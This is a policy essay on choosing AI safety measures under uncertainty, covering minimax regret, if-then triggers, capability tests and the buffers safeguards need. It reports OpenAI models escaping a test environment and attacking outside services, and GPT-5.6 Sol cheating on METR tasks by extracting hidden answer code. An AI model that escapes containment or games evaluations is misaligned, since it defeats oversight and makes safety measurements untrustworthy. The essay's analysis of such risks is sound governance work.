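Security appears on both of Clark's lists, and the two versions differ mainly in amount. Testing also appears twice, once as an industry of independent evaluators and once as a legal duty. A planner therefore has to screen a measure at a particular size and in a particular form, because "better security" and "more testing" are too general to classify as low-regret. A measure large enough to be adequate against the threat may no longer be low-regret.

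Clark welcomed the IFP proposals in *Import AI 468* (August 2026). He compared AI development to a car with an accelerator but no brake pedal and few instruments, and said the proposals would add pedals and sensors. The comparison is a good argument for inexpensive preparation, because a driver can fit a brake without deciding when to use it. But somebody still has to decide when to brake, and the options will no longer be cheap by then.

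### Choosing between a cheap measure and a drastic one

The table below uses invented numbers to show how the screen works when a government can choose only one option. Software hardening means finding and fixing security flaws in widely used programs. The halt is a long, enforced stop to the development of more capable AI.

| Option | Net result without a serious threat | Net result with a serious threat | Regret without | Regret with | Largest regret |
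|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Software hardening | +1 | +8 | 0 | 52 | 52 |
| Long halt | −40 | +60 | 41 | 0 | 41 |

Hardening never does worse than doing nothing, so it passes a no-regret screen. The halt fails because it loses 40 if there is no threat. But hardening has the larger maximum regret. If the threat is real, a government that chose hardening gains 8 when it could have gained 60, a regret of 52. If there is no threat, a government that chose the halt loses 40 when it could have gained 1, a regret of 41. A planner who minimises maximum regret therefore chooses the halt.

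A planner willing to use a probability can compare average results instead. If p is the probability of a serious threat, hardening yields 1 × (1 − p) + 8p = 1 + 7p on average, and the halt yields −40 × (1 − p) + 60p = −40 + 100p. The two are equal when 93p = 41, so the break-even probability is 41/93, about 44%. The halt does better on average only when the probability is higher than that.

People who disagree about the halt may disagree about the entries in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic interventions would make things much worse if superintelligent AI is not so hard to control, which is a claim about the −40. They also doubt that restrictions reduce the danger, so they would reject the +60. Lowering the +60 to +48 would raise the break-even probability to about 51% and reduce hardening's largest regret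 to 40, just below the halt's 41.

The planner did not need a probability to accept hardening. But planners do need one, or a rule to use in its place, when measures compete or when the cheap ones are not enough. Competition can be less stark than in the table. Eight of the 23 IFP recommendations call on Congress to act, and Congress passes a limited number of bills each session. If legislators have time for only three of the eight, knowing that all eight are low-regret will not help them choose.

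### Rules that do without probabilities

The minimax regret rule, also called least worst regret, is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) credits it to the statisticians Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage in the 1950s, and later to the economist Charles Manski, but Zachary dates it to the early 1980s. When he wrote in 2016, planners in Great Britain were using it to decide how much conventional generating capacity to buy several years ahead, without knowing future demand or how much renewable power would be available.

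A simpler rule, usually called max-min, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), on the models economists use for climate policy, describes decisions made this way as often too conservative. In the table, the rule favours hardening, whose worst result is +1. But the table measures every option against doing nothing, so it leaves out the damage from the threat itself. Suppose the threat would cause a loss of 100 if nobody acted. In the dangerous world, the three options then score −100, −92 and −40. The halt's worst result is now −40 and hardening's is −92, so the rule favours the halt, although the measures are as effective as before. Regrets are the same in both versions, because subtracting 100 from every entry in a column does not change the differences between them. Zachary notes this advantage of working with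 regret.

Minimax regret has a different weakness, in that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the government could also subsidise faster AI development, with a result of +15 without the threat and −30 with it. The subsidy's regret in the dangerous world is 90, so it comes last. But it raises the best available result in the safe world from +1 to +15, which raises the halt's regret there from 41 to 55. Hardening's largest regret stays at 52, so the rule now selects hardening instead of the halt, even though nothing about either option or the threat has changed. Zachary calls this dependence "somewhat illogical", and neither the worst-case rule nor an average based on probabilities has this problem.

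Zachary also proved that two extreme scenarios determine the answer when a planner chooses an amount of something and the costs are convex (each further step away from the cheapest amount costs at least as much as the one before). For electricity, the extremes might be very high and very low demand, and planners have records to help them judge what is plausible. For AI, one extreme would usually be the worst catastrophe on the list, and its size is the figure with the least evidence behind it. A planner who avoids estimating the probability of that catastrophe therefore makes the decision depend more heavily on the estimate of its size.

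The rule also gives unlikely worlds as much influence as likely ones. When there are two serious options and each is best in one of two worlds, minimising the largest regret always gives the same answer as treating the worlds as equally likely. In the original table, this means acting as if the threat had a 50% chance, just above the break-even figure of 44%. A government that believed the chance was 10% and followed the rule would still choose the halt, even though it would expect −30 from the halt and +1.7 from hardening.

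Planners can limit this problem by using probabilities where they have them. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied this approach to climate policy, using 100 model structures from published work. Within each structure, the researchers averaged over uncertain numbers to find a good policy. They used minimax regret only across the structures, because experts had no strong consensus on which were right. The most robust policy cut emissions faster. Someone comparing AI measures could similarly use records to estimate the everyday savings from software hardening, and reserve the regret rule for questions that have no such records.

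### Cheap measures first, and the cost of waiting

A government can also decide in stages, hardening software now, watching for evidence of a serious threat, and halting development only if the evidence appears. Suppose, using the table's invented numbers, that evidence of a real threat arrives in time for a fully effective halt half the time, and otherwise comes too late for anything but hardening to help. The result in the dangerous world then averages 34, midway between 60 for a timely halt and 8 for hardening alone, and the result in the safe world is still +1. An immediate halt would be better on average only if the threat's probability exceeded 41/67, about 61%. If the evidence always came in time, an immediate halt would never be better on average.

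However, the figure of one half is a forecast, and the example assumes that a government never halts by mistake. A 5% chance of a false alarm in the safe world would lower the average result there from +1 to about −1, so the plan would no longer be strictly no-regret.

Gathering evidence makes waiting safer. If better monitoring raised the chance of timely evidence from 50% to 80%, the break-even probability for an immediate halt would rise from 61% to about 80%. This helps explain why people who disagree about the danger often agree on transparency. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think drastic intervention would be a mistake, want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal. IFP puts transparency first among its seven areas. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls better understanding of the risk "in itself a regulatory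 safeguard".

Waiting is harder to defend when it relies on an absence of evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* reports the argument that there is time for research on prevention to mature because nobody has yet demonstrated a catastrophic loss of control. This follows only if smaller failures reliably come well before a catastrophe. IFP describes one such failure in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is some evidence that warnings can come before a catastrophe, but it doesn't show how long before.

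Waiting is risky when the response takes longer to build than the threat takes to arrive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that governments must activate "a slow and rickety policy apparatus" for risks that will compound surprisingly quickly. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, list the slow parts of preparing, which include recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers. They expect that a government that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will be too late for a proportionate response. Some losses are also permanent. IFP notes that if a Chinese developer openly released a model with advanced hacking abilities, anyone willing to pay for the computing could use them from then on. A government that waited for evidence of misuse would miss its best chance to prevent the release.

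Acting early has drawbacks, especially when the action is a detailed rule. Winter and Bullock give the example of America's Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to anticipate problems with home taping but became mostly obsolete almost at once because of the personal computer. They also think regulations are hard to change once adopted, so they recommend that governments build expertise and legal powers now and leave most of the rules until later. This is a sensible way to divide the work, provided governments do the early part, which they can easily neglect. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, discusses why governments have so far been reluctant to invest even in resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to drastic intervention.

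Winter and Bullock also argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation. They say that even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted, a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over. This argument depends on probability and on how large the improvement would be. A 5% chance of success justifies $84 million for CAISI if success would be worth more than about $1.7 billion, which seems likely. The same chance would justify $84 billion only if success were worth about $1.7 trillion, and a government would need a forecast of the danger to judge that.

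## Choosing the trigger of an if-then commitment

An if-then commitment postpones the most expensive measures until there is a specific reason to take them. People who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can support the same commitment, but they still have to agree on the trigger, which is the capability or test result that activates it, and on what to do if the tests are unclear. Their disagreement about dates can return at that point, because someone who expected the capability early is likely to treat an unclear result as its arrival, while someone who expected it late is likely to treat it as a false alarm.

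If-then commitments suit dangers that come as a few large, preventable events. The Carnegie Endowment primer warns that such commitments are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, which people may handle better by noticing a trend and reacting to it.

### One trigger in detail

The main example in Holden Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer involves a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The trigger is met if a model's advice would give this person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer then needs safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

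This person's money and education affect when the trigger fires. Someone with $5 million or a relevant degree would need less help to reach a 10% chance, so a trigger based on such a person would fire for a weaker model.

The 10% is a chance per attempt, so the danger to the public also depends on how many people try. One such attempt a year would lead to one successful attack a decade on average, and twenty would lead to two a year. Karnofsky does not estimate the number of attempts, though he notes that few people have the expertise today and that even fewer would want to use it this way. A company can apply the trigger without forecasting how many people will try, but choosing 10% over 1% requires at least a rough idea of the number.

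Whether a model meets the definition also depends on conditions outside the model. The primer points out that strict controls on materials and services might make such weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. If governments relaxed or tightened those controls, a model might start or stop meeting the definition without having changed.

A capability can also justify some safeguards but not others. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its protections, which is a reason to forbid open release once a model reaches the trigger. But open models have large benefits, and Karnofsky thinks some risks may justify better security at companies but not the loss of those benefits. A policy could therefore require better security at one capability level and forbid open release only at a higher one.

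### Testing for the capability

Nobody can directly observe whether a model meets such a definition. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes tests ranging from an ideal experiment that nobody could run to cheap ones that companies run routinely.

| Test | What happens | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal experiment | People like the one in the example try to make and release a real weapon, some with the AI model and some without | Whether the model meets the trigger, but running it would be dangerous and illegal |
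| Laboratory proxy | Volunteers attempt safe tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model | Whether the model helps novices with practical work, at considerable cost and after months of waiting |
| Human expert standing in for AI | Volunteers get advice from an expert through a messaging service | Which steps are hardest and whether remote advice helps, but nothing about a particular model |
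| Question set | The model answers questions on chemistry or biology | That a model with poor scores is probably not dangerous |

Answering question sets is easier than advising a real attacker, so a model that fails them would probably fail at the harder job as well, but a model that passes may still be a poor adviser. Question sets were therefore adequate tests while models did badly on them, and became much less useful once models did well.

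Testers can also misread individual results. A model may look safer than it is because it failed a test after being prompted badly or not given the right tools, or more dangerous than it is because it passed a test whose questions and answers were in its training data. Karnofsky recommends that experienced researchers try hard to get the best performance out of a model before anyone relies on a low score.

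The experiment with human experts can be done before any dangerous model exists. If novices advised by an expert still failed, there would be little reason to fear an AI model that was only as good as the expert. If they succeeded, their messages with the expert would show where advice had helped most, and testers could turn those exchanges into quick, automated questions for future models.

### What makes a trigger worth having

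*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed five criteria for choosing triggers. Karnofsky presented the paper as a way to start discussion, and disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic.

A trigger should correspond to a plausible account of how the capability would harm society. The commitment should also mainly cover safeguards that take years to develop or cost too much to install on suspicion. Developers can adopt quick, cheap safeguards as soon as the danger seems at all plausible, as they would any low-regret measure.

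The potential damage without safeguards should be very large. Karnofsky looked for either a "nontrivial" likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a "substantial" likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. He counted only the damage that would remain after people had responded to the first incidents. Criminals might use AI for large-scale fraud, for example, but early losses would lead banks to invest in detection, perhaps before the total became catastrophic.

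Neither likelihood has a number attached, although both matter a great deal. Suppose releasing an unprotected model adds one percentage point to the annual chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so safeguards that removed the danger would be worth adopting if they cost less than that, including the cost of delaying useful products. If the model adds only a tenth of a percentage point, the limit falls to $100 million a year. Karnofsky accepts that judgements about likelihood and risk tolerance will "inevitably play a large role" in which commitments people make.

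His remaining criteria are that the description of a trigger should be specific enough to guide the design of tests, and that the capability might emerge relatively soon. The timing criterion requires a forecast of dates, though a much weaker one than a company needs to set a deadline. If the forecast is too early, testers waste some effort on a trigger that never fires. A forecast that is too late is a more serious error, because the capability may arrive with no trigger in place.

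Karnofsky applied the criteria to get six candidate triggers.

| Capability | His view of the potential damage |
|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on a chemical or biological weapon | Trillions of dollars or more, by comparison with Covid-19 |
| Bringing several modest state weapons programmes up to the level of top experts | Possibly much worse than a natural pandemic |
| Making professional persuasion far more cost-effective | Hard to express in money; it could undermine elections |
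| Bringing a modest state's hacking operations up to the level of leading intelligence services | Hard to estimate, and a weaker case than some others |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery or use of serious software flaws | Perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year, again a weaker case |
| Automating AI research or greatly accelerating it | Speculative and disputed, with the most extreme scenarios |

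For each one he also described a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that somebody could in principle run within about a year. For the first row, the model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Designers of cheaper tests could then choose tasks that a model must be able to do before it could pass the limit eval. Company policies in 2024 used looser wording, such as OpenAI's "meaningfully improved assistance", which left testers to decide how much improvement was meaningful.

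A model that passed a limit eval might still be harmless, because helping an amateur in a controlled test is different from helping a criminal in the world. But no harder test would be available to find out. Karnofsky suggests that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and adopt safeguards, even costly ones.

### Neither shown safe nor shown dangerous

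In practice, the difficulty began long before models reached the limit evals. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having determined that the model needed them. Its policy called for them if a model reached the capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had been able to rule out the need for them with its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but not with Opus 4. It installed filters against a narrow class of weapons-related requests and more than 100 security controls, mostly aimed at sophisticated non-state attackers. It kept the option of removing these safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

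Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that passing them was not a strong argument that the risk was high either. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had expected clearer thresholds and had hoped to use them to persuade other companies and governments to act as well, but its own uncertainty made that case weak.

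An experiment published in the same month shows why better tests may not resolve the ambiguity quickly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory proxy test like the one in Karnofsky's list. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off, as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without a teacher on five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus.

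Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Because so few finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

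Suppose a company had promised to install safeguards if AI at least doubled a novice's chance of success. The company could not tell from this result whether the trigger had been met, because the interval includes multiples of 0.74 (AI as a hindrance), 1 (no effect) and 1.42, but also 2.5. A curve fitted to the published figures, assuming the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, gives a chance of about 13% that the true multiple is at least 2. The company could not rule out a doubling at that probability, but it would be far from having enough evidence to conclude that one had occurred.

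A trigger set at a 10% chance of success would be no easier to judge. Only four of 77 people succeeded, so the true completion rate under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. The conditions also differed from those in Karnofsky's example. Participants had some advantages, since they had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did some tasks that were easier than the real work. But they had less time, about 156 hours each, compared with six months for the person in the example.

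A larger trial would narrow the interval. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were far lower, and the researchers calculated that at those rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a true doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as this trial had.

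It would also need time, which is scarcer. Participants received access to the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, only partway through the trial, and to Opus 4.1 only four days before it ended. By the time the results appeared, the models they described were at least six months old. Anthropic also complains that studies of this kind take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

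Some of the evidence from the trial was clearer. People with AI did at least as well as those without it at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and on one task, growing cells, they succeeded about six days earlier on average. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst case, since newer models make fewer errors and more practised users might get more out of them.

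### Doubts about hacking and research

In August 2026, OpenAI faced the same problem with a model's hacking ability. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in its safety policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded to this uncertainty by expanding its testing, pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and planning to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

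This doubt lasted 25 days. On 1 September, after more testing, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This capability is close to the software-flaw trigger, for which Karnofsky had thought the case for large damage was weaker than for some others. Companies can test hacking on computers, without recruiting novices or waiting for cells to grow, which probably helps explain why the answer came so much faster than in biology. Acting on the doubt turned out to be right here, but one case doesn't show how often such a precaution would be a false alarm.

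Tests that run entirely on computers can be ambiguous as well. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tries to measure a model's time horizon, meaning how long people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol often broke the rules, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any public model it had tested in the same setup.

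| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. More testing of the same kind would not have resolved the differences between them, which come mainly from different definitions of doing the task. The right definition may also depend on the trigger. Breaking into a hidden test suite is relevant to a trigger about hacking, but it is a poor sign that a model can do honest research.

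METR still had to judge whether the model had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It concluded that the model had not, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the post before publication, although METR reports changing none of its conclusions as a result. The reliance on a trend matters more for anyone who hopes to avoid forecasts, because once the direct measurement failed, METR judged a present capability partly by what past progress would predict. The trend would have been misleading if the model had been a sudden leap.

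Anthropic also had trouble with its own threshold for AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but added a caveat about how confidently it could rule this out.

### A rule for doubtful cases

Since unclear results are common, a commitment should include a rule for them. A developer can take the promised action unless somebody shows that the model is safe, or only if somebody shows that it is dangerous. The companies followed the first rule with Claude Opus 4 and Astra. Both rules depend on an unstated probability, because people have to decide how much evidence is enough to show that a model is safe or dangerous.

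An if-then commitment is useless if its trigger requires certainty that a model is dangerous or certainty that it is safe. A developer who added safeguards only once danger was certain would be waiting for an attack. Requiring certainty of safety before omitting safeguards would mean applying every safeguard to every model, because, as the Carnegie Endowment primer says, it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely.

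Suppose the trigger is set at double and both rules use a 95% standard of proof. On the rough calculation from the laboratory trial, there is a 13% chance that the multiple is 2 or more. A developer following the rule "act unless shown safe" would install the safeguards, because it leaves them off only if that chance is below 5%. A developer with the same estimate following the rule "act only if shown dangerous" would do nothing, because it needs the chance to be above 95%.

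Either cutoff can be sensible, depending on the safeguard's cost and the loss it would prevent. If a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss of L when the capability is present, it is worth having on average when the probability of the capability is above the break-even probability C/L. A 5% cutoff therefore suits a safeguard that would prevent a loss at least twenty times its cost, while a 95% cutoff makes sense only if the loss is barely larger than the cost.

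Safeguards differ so much in cost that one cutoff is unlikely to suit them all. The table uses invented costs. It assumes that a model with the capability would cause an expected loss of $10 billion if nobody acted, and that each safeguard alone would prevent the entire loss.

| Measure | Cost | Break-even probability | Worth taking at 13%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on dangerous requests | $100 million | 1% | Yes |
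| Six-month delay to release | $2 billion | 20% | No |
| Halt to further development | $8 billion | 80% | No |

On these figures, a developer should use filters unless the model is shown to be safe, but should require strong evidence of danger before halting development. Anthropic's 2025 decision to use filters fits this pattern. The filters added moderate computing costs and sometimes blocked legitimate queries, which are modest drawbacks for protection against an uncertain risk.

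The calculation also shows how much of the disagreement a better test could remove. At a 13% probability, the filters are worth their cost if the expected loss is above about $770 million, so people who estimate the loss at $1 billion and at $100 billion can agree on them. They will still disagree about the halt, which is worthwhile only if the loss is above about $62 billion, because no laboratory trial can measure that loss.

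The rule for doubtful cases also affects how thoroughly developers test. A developer that has to act only if its model is shown to be dangerous, and would rather not act, benefits from weak tests. A trial with a 36% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it 64% of the time, and each miss lets the developer carry on as before. If the developer has to act unless the model is shown to be safe, it has a reason to pay for a good trial, because a poor one will rarely show that. In the study by Hong and colleagues, the AI group completed the core tasks slightly less often than the internet group, but the interval for that comparison extended to 2.62, so the study could not rule out a doubling.

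This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, but doing so works only if the developer can get the proof. If no affordable trial could clear a model, the developer would pay for the safeguards either way and would have no reason to run a trial. A regulator could address this by stating in advance which result would be enough, such as less than a 5% chance that the model doubles novices' success in a trial of a stated size. Developers would then know what evidence to collect, and would find it harder to dispute the standard after seeing the result.

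Even with an agreed standard, someone has to estimate the probability for the model in question, and the best evidence will usually come from an older model. The 13% figure describes models from mid-2025. Someone who expects rapid progress would estimate a higher probability for a model released a year later, while someone who thinks laboratory skill depends mostly on practice might estimate about the same. Both estimates are forecasts of capabilities, but they cover a much shorter period than forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, and a new trial could check them.

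## Working out how early the trigger must fire

If-then commitments remove the need to agree on when models will become dangerous, but they still require forecasts of capabilities. Safeguards take time to build, so a trigger that fires only once a model is dangerous fires too late. How much earlier it should fire depends on how fast capabilities are growing and how long the safeguards will take to build.

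Lead time is the time between the trigger firing and the dangerous capability arriving. Developers create it by setting the trigger below the dangerous level, and the gap between the two levels is the buffer. The buffer lets developers build safeguards before the dangerous capability arrives. Without one, a developer could stop all development when the capability arrives and restart once the safeguards are finished. That would need no forecast of capabilities, but if a safeguard took a year to build, development would stop for a year while a dangerous model was stored on poorly protected computers.

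### The size of the buffer

Suppose capability doubles every d months and the safeguards take M months to build. Capability doubles M/d times over those M months, so it grows by a factor of k = 2^(M/d). The trigger must therefore be set at 1/k of the dangerous level for the safeguards to be ready in time.

The usual evidence for d is METR's time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, 131 days (a little over four months) since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are close to four months. The UK AI Security Institute gave 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), based on tasks that models complete 80% of the time instead of half. Anthropic gave "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

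The table assumes that safeguards take 12 months and that a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, about a month of work. Both figures are invented.

| Doubling time | Buffer needed (k) | Task length at which the trigger fires | Lead time from a buffer of 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 | 49 hours | 12 months |
| 4 months | 8 | 20 hours | 6.9 months |
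| 89 days | 17 | 9 hours | 5 months |

The last column shows what happens if a developer plans for seven-month doubling and is wrong. If doubling takes four months, a buffer of 3.3 leaves only about 6.9 months for a 12-month job. The developer must then either keep its promise and delay its model for about five months, or break it and expose the public to an unprotected model for that time.

A developer can also set the buffer too large. If the buffer is 8 and capability doubles every seven months, the trigger fires 21 months ahead and the safeguards are ready nine months early. Suppose a month of delay is ten times as bad as a month of running safeguards before anyone needs them. The larger buffer is then better on average if the chance of the four-month rate is above about 15%. A developer who thinks the seven-month rate is much more likely may therefore still do better to plan for the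 four-month one. This calculation leaves out the possibility that safeguards built early will work poorly for later models.

Underestimating M is as harmful as overestimating d. A project that takes 21 months when capability doubles every seven months needs a buffer of 8, the same as one that takes 12 months when capability doubles every four. Anthropic's experience gives a rough idea of how long such work takes. It published its first policy in September 2023 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards 20 months later, in May 2025. Some of that time may have gone on other things, but the company said its security and safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready. Safeguards that took the full 20 months would need a buffer of about 7 if capability doubled every seven months, and 32 if it doubled every four.

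### Task length is a loose guide to danger

The length of the coding tasks that a model can handle may be a poor guide to how well it would advise a novice in a laboratory. The danger may also grow in jumps. If amateurs usually fail at one difficult step in making a weapon, better advice on the other steps will hardly help them, but modestly better advice on that step could help them a great deal. In that case, the formula would overstate the lead time because it assumes smooth growth.

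METR said in May 2026 that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only the 9-hour trigger in the table falls below that limit. A developer that wanted a measurable trigger would have to set it at 16 hours or less, which means a buffer of at least 10. A buffer of 10 gives about 13 months of lead time if capability doubles every four months and 23 if it doubles every seven.

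Errors in measuring the trigger also reduce lead time. METR's usual method put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon between 5 and 40 hours, an eightfold range that equals a year of progress if horizons double every four months.

The growth rate itself could change, most worryingly if AI systems speed up AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a Critical threshold for this kind of self-improvement, which a model can meet in two ways. The first, a leading indicator, is being a superhuman research scientist. The second, a lagging indicator, is producing an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model in a fifth of the time that such progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Three months at that pace equals 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace, so a company that waited for the lagging indicator would have used up most buffers before the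 trigger fired. At five times the 2024 pace, a four-month doubling time would shrink to about 24 days, and a buffer of 8 would last ten weeks instead of a year.

### Forecasts in company policies

OpenAI included forecasting in its policy from the start. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks". The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes a clause that required OpenAI to strengthen its security if its models reached, or were "forecasted to reach", the High risk level. The same wording applied to model deployment.

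Under this clause, a forecast alone can fire the trigger. This avoids having to translate months into a level of capability, but it brings back the dispute about dates that if-then commitments are supposed to avoid. An employee who expects the capability in six months will think the trigger has fired, while a colleague who expects it in five years will not. An outsider would also find it hard to prove that a company had made such a forecast and ignored it, because a forecast, unlike a test score, may leave no record.

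The 2025 version uses an earlier milestone to gain time. A model meets the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI set this milestone because the Critical level will require large investments in safety research, operations and security, and it wants to have made significant progress on them by the time it reaches High. Whether High comes early enough depends on how long a model takes to get from there to Critical, and so again on growth rates. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

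OpenAI has sometimes acted before a threshold was reached. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security controls. It had less time with Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that early evidence of Critical hacking ability, along with the Hugging Face incident and rapid progress in its own research, had "added urgency" to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment. That work was unfinished when the evidence arrived, so OpenAI had to slow development to gain time.

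In its 2024 framework, also quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, Google DeepMind promised "early warning evaluations" that would leave an adequate buffer before the dangerous level. If a model reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause or use more precise tests to make sure the model stayed below the dangerous level. A more precise test can gain time because part of any buffer allows for measurement error. But it gains only that part, and capability keeps growing while the testers work.

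### How often to test

A trigger cannot fire until somebody tests the model, so the interval between tests also uses up lead time. If a developer tests every T months, capability may have passed the trigger almost T months before anyone notices, so the buffer must be 2^((M+T)/d) to cover the worst case. If safeguards take 12 months and capability doubles every four, testing every three months raises the required buffer from 8 to about 13, and testing every six months raises it to about 23. Anthropic's policy now calls for published risk reports every three to six months.

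Companies have also tied testing to computing power. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", the computing power used in training adjusted for better methods. OpenAI's beta framework required them whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. A developer can follow either rule without predicting how fast training will expand, because faster expansion brings the tests sooner. The weakness is that a model can gain abilities without more training compute, for example from better tools.

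Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, larger than its fourfold interval between tests, so that a model that fell just short of the trigger at one test would still be below the dangerous level at the next. This left a 1.5-fold margin for running the tests. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the fourfold interval would last about seven months and the margin about two. Testers who took three months could then find the model already past the dangerous level.

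This buffer was large enough to let Anthropic stop in time, but it did not cover building safeguards. Under the 2023 policy, the company would pause if the safeguards were not ready when the trigger fired. Anthropic could therefore choose the size of the buffer without estimating M, but it needed that estimate to know how long a pause might last.

### Dates in the European code

The European Union asks companies for dates. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary, but the Act's legal duties are binding.

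A company that signs the Code divides each major risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. It must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or forecasts made with other companies. It must state its assumptions and uncertainties, and must use its best efforts to gather information for these estimates after a model goes on sale.

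The Code also requires a company to take measures before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will "soon" be unacceptable. The requirement gives no number of months for "soon". A company could define it as the time its next safeguards will take to build. A risk 12 months away would then count as soon if the safeguards take 14 months, but not if they take three. The company must also include a safety margin that allows for capability improvements after the assessment and for the accuracy of similar assessments in the past.

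Signatories must also review their whole framework at least every 12 months, taking into account how they expect to develop and use their models over the following year. At the four-month doubling rate, capability would grow eightfold between annual reviews. The Code does require an earlier review if a signatory has reasonable grounds to think its framework has become, or will become, inadequate.

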